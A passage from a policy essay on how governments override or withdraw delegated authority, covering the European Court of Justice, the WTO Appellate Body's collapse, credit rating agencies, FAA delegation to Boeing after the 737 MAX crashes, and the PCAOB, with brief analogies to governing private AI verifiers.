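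Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that governments were too divided for the threat of override to be credible, and that disobedience gave the legal system more cases rather than paralysing it, because a state that breaks a rule attracts lawsuits. Even when governments reversed the effects of a ruling, the Court continued in the direction it had already taken. In *How the European Legal System Works* (2012), they describe the Court as a trustee that can determine the scope of its own authority, rather than an agent that serves the member states.

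The argument was also about why European integration happens. Intergovernmentalists think national governments control its pace, while neofunctionalists think traders, litigants and EU institutions push it further than governments planned. Stone Sweet and Brunell claimed the data overwhelmingly favoured neofunctionalism. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla replied in the same journal issue with *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration*, rejecting both the criticism of their theory and the new reading of the evidence. They also retested the neofunctionalist predictions and found no support for them.

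Larsson (2020), in *Political and constitutional overrides*, attributes much of this dispute to definitions. Stone Sweet and Brunell count only laws that nullify a ruling, while others also count laws that change its effects. Larsson examined 27 rulings from 1997 to 2008 in which the Court favoured deeper integration even though governments with at least 30% of the Council's votes opposed it. Seven of these rulings led to new laws that undid or limited their effects. In three of the seven, the new law nullified the ruling for people in the plaintiff's position. Since Larsson chose the cases that governments had resisted most, seven in 27 is probably well above the usual rate.

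One of the three concerned Yvonne Watts, a British patient who went to France for hospital treatment. As Larsson explains, the Court held that a patient in her position could recover the full cost even if treatment was cheaper at home. A 2011 directive capped repayment at the home price. For an operation costing €8,000 abroad and €6,000 at home, the patient would pay the extra €2,000. In another case the Court held that even a very brief job could make someone a "worker" with rights under EU law. The governments and Parliament responded by generally requiring a year's work, which left people in the plaintiff's position worse off than before she sued.

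Parliament can also protect a ruling, as when it blocked a proposal to override a judgment on working time. Larsson found no law in the sample that reduced the Court's mandate, and in several later cases the Court applied the new laws without striking them down.

We can't tell how much the threat of an override matters by counting overrides, because a court that avoided every risky ruling would never be overridden. But Larsson's cases show that governments can undo a ruling's effects more easily than Stone Sweet and Brunell's narrow definition implies. Developers unhappy with a broad reading of "serious incident" in the AI Act could lobby for the same kind of change.

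### How the WTO's judges built precedent

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect. The governments that founded the WTO reversed the rule, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. They also created the Appellate Body to hear appeals on points of law. It had seven members, here called judges, who served four-year terms that could be renewed once. Three of them heard each appeal. If the loser disobeyed the ruling, the winner could get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

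Under the founding agreements, only the member governments can adopt authoritative interpretations, by a three-quarters majority, and rulings can't add to members' obligations. The agreements don't make rulings binding in later disputes, but the Appellate Body followed its own earlier decisions and expected the panels below it to do the same.

A dispute between Mexico and the United States over stainless steel exposed this practice. Countries may charge extra duties on dumped goods, meaning goods exported for less than their normal value. Suppose that value is $100 and a Mexican firm sells one unit in the United States for $90 and another for $110. The $10 shortfall and the $10 excess cancel out, so on average there is no dumping. The United States used a method called zeroing, which counts the excess as zero. That leaves $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, enough to justify a 5% duty.

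The Appellate Body had already ruled against zeroing several times, but the panel in the Mexican case interpreted the agreement for itself and accepted the method in the kind of review at issue. In April 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel. It said that the same legal question should get the same answer in later cases unless there were "cogent reasons" for a different one. Exporters could then rely on earlier rulings without arguing each point again. But a government that lost one case would face the same interpretation in future cases, even if it thought its negotiators had never agreed to it.

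### Why the United States objected

The United States had a serious argument about zeroing. Its negotiators had obtained a clause requiring WTO adjudicators to accept a national authority's reading of the anti-dumping agreement if the text permitted more than one reading, much as US courts then deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. The United States complained that the Appellate Body had made the clause meaningless by insisting that the text on zeroing had only one permissible reading.

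American officials also objected that the Appellate Body treated its rulings as precedent, exceeded the 90-day limit for appeals and let judges finish cases after their terms had ended. The complaint about deadlines was hard to deny. The Appellate Body's defenders could respond to the complaint about precedent by pointing out that the governments had asked for "security and predictability", which would be hard to provide if each panel started afresh.

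The United States had no realistic way to override the readings it disliked. By 2016 the WTO had 164 members, who normally decide by consensus and had never used their power to adopt an authoritative interpretation. Most of the countries involved in the zeroing disputes also opposed zeroing, so an easier voting rule might not have helped.

### How appeals stopped

Appointments to the Appellate Body also required consensus, which gave each member a veto. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing rulings in which he had taken part. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. As terms expired, the number of judges fell, and after December 10, 2019 only one remained. The Biden administration kept the block. By 2025, a proposal backed by 130 members to start filling the seats had failed more than 80 times.

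Panels still hear disputes, but a panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges, a tactic known as appealing "into the void". Indonesia did this in December 2022 after a panel ruled for the EU over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same the following month with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The panels' legal powers hadn't changed, but losing countries could escape their rulings much more easily once nobody could decide an appeal.

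In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that use this tactic. A year earlier, it had joined China, Canada and others in a substitute appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to send each appeal to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, whose award binds both sides without a vote of the WTO's members. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, by which time the arrangement covered more than 50 WTO members.

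The arrangement had produced two awards by mid-2025. In December 2022 its arbitrators mostly upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In July 2025 they ruled for the EU in a dispute with China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad, reversing the panel's main findings. Two awards in five years is few, but some members may have settled or accepted a panel's ruling because they could no longer block it by appealing. The United States, India and Indonesia had all appealed rulings to the defunct Appellate Body, and none of them had joined the arrangement by mid-2025.

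### Why the European Court is harder to stop

One government could stop the Appellate Body from functioning, although the override model alone would suggest that it was safer than the European Court. Changing one of the Appellate Body's readings took three-quarters of the WTO's members and, by custom, all of them, while a qualified majority of governments and Parliament can undo many of the European Court's rulings. In the example with three governments, the government at level 2 can't change a reading of 7 if change needs unanimity. But if appointments need unanimity too, it can block them until the judges' terms end and nobody is left to apply the reading.

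EU governments also appoint the European Court's judges by common accord, so one of them could in principle veto a candidate. But under the Court's statute, a judge whose term has ended normally stays in office until a successor takes over, so a government that blocked every replacement would just keep the old judges. Appellate Body judges whose terms had ended could only finish appeals they had already started, and the United States objected even to that.

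The European Court also has many more people depending on it. Companies and citizens can bring EU law into their own countries' courts, and national judges need the European Court's answers to decide those cases. Only governments could bring disputes to the WTO, and neither US nor EU courts normally let a company use WTO rules to overturn domestic law. As a result, no American judge had to put a case on hold when the Appellate Body stopped working.

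Differences in power may also explain part of the outcome. The United States could do without the Appellate Body more easily than most EU countries could do without the single market. A member state can escape the European Court by leaving the EU, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, but it gives up its place in that market. The United States kept its WTO membership, including the right to bring complaints, while it blocked the appointment of judges.

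A private standards body like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the Appellate Body's problem on a smaller scale. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to agree on who interprets its rules, a company that disliked the interpreters' reading of "release" could block their replacements. Letting interpreters stay until their successors take over would keep the posts filled, but it could also keep a poor interpreter in place for too long.

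## Credit ratings, aircraft certification and audit oversight: how delegated authority is withdrawn

The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new judges. A legislature that has delegated a power to a private body can usually withdraw it more directly by changing the law. But people may keep following the body by choice, and the government may no longer know how to do the work itself. Congress and federal agencies have run into both problems since 2008. They tried to reduce the power of credit rating agencies after the financial crisis and of Boeing's in-house certifiers after two crashes. Since 2025 they have also tried to abolish or shrink the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors.

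### How a private grade became legally decisive

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades from BBB up to the top grade, AAA, count as "investment grade". Investors were once free to ignore these grades. In 1936, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade (Carrier Management, 2013). This made the private agencies' grades binding on banks, even when a bank's own analysts thought a lower-rated bond was safe.

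In 1975 the SEC began using credit ratings in its net capital rule, which makes brokers keep enough capital to absorb falls in the value of their investments. Suppose the rule let a broker count a well-rated $100 bond as $93 of capital and a poorly rated one as $85. A downgrade would reduce the broker's counted capital by $8 per bond even if the market price hadn't moved.

Only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO) counted for regulatory purposes. The SEC's staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified, and the SEC added four more agencies by 2000, but it never defined the term. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the SEC's approach as "we know it when we see it". A new agency needed national recognition to qualify, but would have struggled to gain that recognition without NRSRO status. Congress replaced this system with formal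 registration in 2006.

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Around 1970 they began charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. This created the same conflict of interest as letting AI developers pay their own verifiers. The conflict was worst for securities backed by home loans, because a few investment banks arranged most of them and could take the next deal to a more generous agency.

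### What the top grade was worth in 2008

An investment bank created these securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling different claims on the repayments. If a pool held $100 million of loans and the senior security had first claim on $80 million, its holders would lose nothing until losses from defaults exceeded $20 million. The agencies rated most of these senior securities AAA, assuming that house prices wouldn't fall steeply across the country at once.

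Under banking rules, a security's credit rating strongly affected how much capital a bank had to hold against it. From 2002, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by similar loans. If the rating agencies cut a security to BB, just below investment grade, the requirement rose to $16.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. After house prices fell across the country, Moody's downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission called the three main credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", a verdict that their small rival Egan-Jones (2026) still quotes.

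The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that, despite the downgrades, AAA securities backed by home loans, excluding those from government-sponsored issuers, had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. This is a fair point in the agencies' defence, but buyers of AAA securities had expected almost no losses. A bank whose capital requirement rose tenfold after a downgrade in 2008 also needed the capital immediately, years before it could know how many homeowners would repay their loans.

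### Taking ratings out of federal rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its rules, remove references to credit ratings and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. Under the replacement the Comptroller of the Currency adopted in 2012, a bank must decide for itself whether a bond has a low risk of default. It may still consult ratings, and a small bank with two people managing its investments will probably read the rating first and then document its reasons for agreeing.

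The SEC didn't vote to remove credit ratings from its net capital rule until December 2013, and it was still removing references to them from another rule in June 2023.

Congress also tried to make the agencies more accountable by ending their exemption from liability as experts when an issuer quoted a rating in its sales documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But an SEC rule required the sales documents for publicly offered asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so new public offerings stopped within days. The SEC's staff then told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and later extended this relief indefinitely. The agencies avoided the new liability by withholding their consent, which worked because the market couldn't operate without them.

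Another reform would have had a public board, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency for each new mortgage security, much as Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI verifiers. The SEC sent Congress a study of assigned ratings in December 2012, which is listed in its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, but it never created such a board.

### Why the same three agencies still lead

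The large agencies lost little of their market. The SEC (2025) reports that they accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. At the end of 2024 their share was 93.4% (S&P 49.6%, Moody's 31.4% and Fitch 12.4%), according to *Harflerle ülkelerin kaderini belirliyorlar! Dünyanın borcuna 3 şirket hükmediyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim that draws on SEC data.

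These figures count ratings reported by agencies registered in the United States. About three-quarters of the ratings are of government debt, where a single city may have many small bonds. Excluding government debt, the big three had about 79% of ratings at the end of 2023. They had 67% of ratings on asset-backed securities, where they had failed most badly, and two medium-sized agencies had nearly all the rest. Smaller rivals have made some progress, but the big three still earn about 91% of the industry's revenue.

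One reason is that Congress removed ratings from federal rules but had no control over private contracts or the policies of state pension funds. Open Banker, a newsletter that argues for more competition, reports that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several investment programmes. A company that wants CalPERS to buy its bonds under those programmes has to hire one of the three. Investors comparing bonds from different countries also benefit from a familiar scale, which a new agency can't offer until many borrowers have paid for its ratings.

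Ratings also keep some legal force, because Dodd-Frank's instruction applied only to federal agencies and state regulators let insurers use ratings to calculate how much capital to hold. The SEC reports that small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings (those not available to the general public) on insurers' investments. The big three therefore do worse where regulators recognise many agencies than where investors' own policies name those three. But a lenient small agency is no safer than a lenient large one, and an insurer choosing among several agencies has a reason to prefer the most generous.

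The SEC still decides who may call itself an NRSRO. *SEC Casts Doubt On Egan-Jones' Reentry Into Bond Ratings* (Corso, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the SEC declined to restore Egan-Jones's permission to rate government bonds, which it had withdrawn 13 years earlier. Egan-Jones says investors, not issuers, mainly pay for its ratings. The SEC may have had good reasons to refuse, but the refusal left the dominant agencies with one fewer competitor.

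### Boeing employees who certify for the government

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a new airliner's design, and each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA lets some companies, including Boeing, do parts of this work on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work is made up of Boeing employees, though the FAA (2026) calls it "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

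Delegation lets the government use engineers it couldn't afford to hire, and those engineers know the aircraft better than a visiting official would. They also depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's unit, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Three weeks before the first crash, Congress nevertheless passed a law directing the FAA to let companies make full use of their delegated functions unless safety or the public interest required a limit.

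A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators found that flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

A House committee's investigation traced part of the problem to how Boeing had classified the MCAS software. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, increasing how far it could move part of the tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had the final say over the pilots' manual, but its officials responsible for pilot training didn't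 know about this change when they let Boeing leave MCAS out.

### What the FAA took back, and what it returned

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. It also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production quality problems. But the Boeing unit that certifies on the FAA's behalf kept doing other certification work, including on designs.

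The FAA took back the power to check finished planes but left some design review delegated, even though both crashed planes had been dangerous as designed. It had a practical reason for this, because its inspectors could check a finished plane, but it would have needed hundreds more specialist engineers to review every part of a design.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limits how the FAA delegates the certification of designs. The FAA must now approve the people a company selects for its certification unit and give them government advisers, and the company may not interfere with their work. The FAA can't delegate its findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of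 any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. This duty depends on what a system does, so Boeing couldn't have avoided it by describing MCAS as an addition to an older system.

The FAA could still miss defects when it issued the certificates itself. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that secured it. The FAA had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate, but an inspector can't easily see those bolts once the interior is installed. The FAA responded to the blowout by capping MAX production at 38 a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

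From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA compared the results and said that findings on production quality were similar whichever of them issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, it gave Boeing back the power to certify all new MAX and 787 planes. The comparison is better evidence than a promise to improve, but Boeing's certifiers knew that the FAA was watching them. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same defects.

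The FAA (2025) said that sharing the work would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they might have noticed the missing bolts. On that reasoning, the agency could make flying safer by giving some of the work back. Airways notes that the restored power covers individual aircraft, not the two type designs.

### An audit regulator that its supervisor can replace

Before 2002, American auditors mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, around the time Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. After a similar scandal at WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that writes standards for audits of public companies, inspects the audit firms and punishes violations. Public companies and brokers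 pay for it through compulsory fees.

The SEC appoints the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and must approve the board's standards and budget, as Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated* explains. Originally, the SEC could dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada audit firm, challenged this arrangement after receiving a critical inspection report. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the members had too much protection. It reasoned that the President had too little control over people enforcing federal law, because he couldn't dismiss the members himself and, as the Court understood it, couldn't freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners either.

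The Court removed the limit on dismissing board members but left the board's powers intact, though it could have struck down the whole board. The firm that sued remained subject to inspection, and the SEC could now replace board members at will. This made the board more accountable to elected officials, but also easier for them to weaken without changing the law.

The first Trump administration proposed folding the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) into the SEC starting in 2022, to save up to $580 million by 2030. In 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have done so. The Senate considered the bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but restricts the bill to provisions that mainly concern the budget. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* credits the Senate's parliamentarian with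 stopping the clause, and the bill that President Trump signed on July 4 didn't contain it.

The board's critics include a former member as well as auditors who resent inspections. *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator* (Ho, 2026) reports that Christina Ho, who served until January 2026, blamed the board's structure for unchecked spending, inefficient inspections and misplaced enforcement priorities. The board's supporters answer that Enron showed what happens without a dedicated regulator. Both sides could be right, since a regulator can waste money and still catch bad audits.

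Congress left the board in place, but the SEC changed much of it. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Under pressure from the SEC, the board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Ho (2025) reports in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* that it also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. In January 2026, the SEC named three new members and a new chair, Jim Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm EY. In August, the board was planning to close its office for investors' concerns, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

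The new leadership is also changing how the board inspects firms. On November 2, 2026, the SEC approved amendments to the board's quality-control standard. Vien explains in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. Inspecting these systems makes sense because a weak one can spoil hundreds of audits. But a firm's staff may ignore an excellent manual, and an inspector would find that out from the audit files.

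As of early December 2026, the PCAOB still sets standards, inspects firms and brings cases. In September, a federal court in Washington ruled against two anonymous auditors who had challenged the PCAOB's disciplinary proceedings. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units in November, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit.

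### Whether the government could do the work itself

Federal regulators had never built the expertise to replace the rating agencies. The three largest agencies employ 4,413 credit analysts, and a statute bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Regulators therefore left banks to judge credit risk themselves or used formulas instead. In 2009, state insurance regulators replaced ratings in a different way, by hiring PIMCO, an investment manager, to estimate losses on insurers' mortgage securities. This removed issuers' influence over the assessment, but the regulators still relied on a private company's expertise.

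The FAA had enough inspectors to take over one well-defined task at short notice, but not enough engineers to take over design work. The SEC falls between those two cases. It employs many accountants and already shares the power to punish auditors. It asked for $100 million to absorb the PCAOB's work, about a quarter of what the board was spending, and its chair said he would probably need more. Abolishing the PCAOB would have ended the fees that pay for inspections, so taxpayers would have had to cover the cost.

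Funding alone would not have let the SEC take over all of the PCAOB's work. Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?* notes that a 2022 agreement with China lets PCAOB employees inspect Chinese audit firms but doesn't cover US government employees. The law firm thinks China would be unlikely to admit SEC inspectors, and that restoring foreign inspections could take years. The private status that the PCAOB's critics dislike therefore makes it harder to replace.

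### Authority that outlives its legal basis

Credit ratings kept much of their authority without the backing of federal rules because investors can use them without anyone's permission. A pension fund that trusts S&P can simply read the grade, which the issuer has already paid for. If a state approved a private AI verifier and banks then wrote its grades into their purchasing contracts, the verifier might likewise keep much of its influence after the state withdrew its approval.

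Boeing's certifiers had no such independent following, because an airline needs a certificate to fly a plane legally and doesn't care whether a Boeing employee or an FAA inspector signs it. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgment of American aircraft, but they deferred to it less after the second 737 MAX crash, even though the FAA kept all its legal powers. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did, and the EU's regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

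Auditors might well keep using the PCAOB's standards if the board were abolished. They have trained on them for two decades, and under the 2025 plan the SEC would have taken over the board's rules, according to CFO Dive. The board's inspections could not continue without a law, because audit files are confidential and no investor can make a firm hand them over. A private AI verifier would face the same limit if a state withdrew its approval. Customers could still trust the verifier's published grades, but if its access to unreleased models had depended on that approval, it would have much less to base new grades on.
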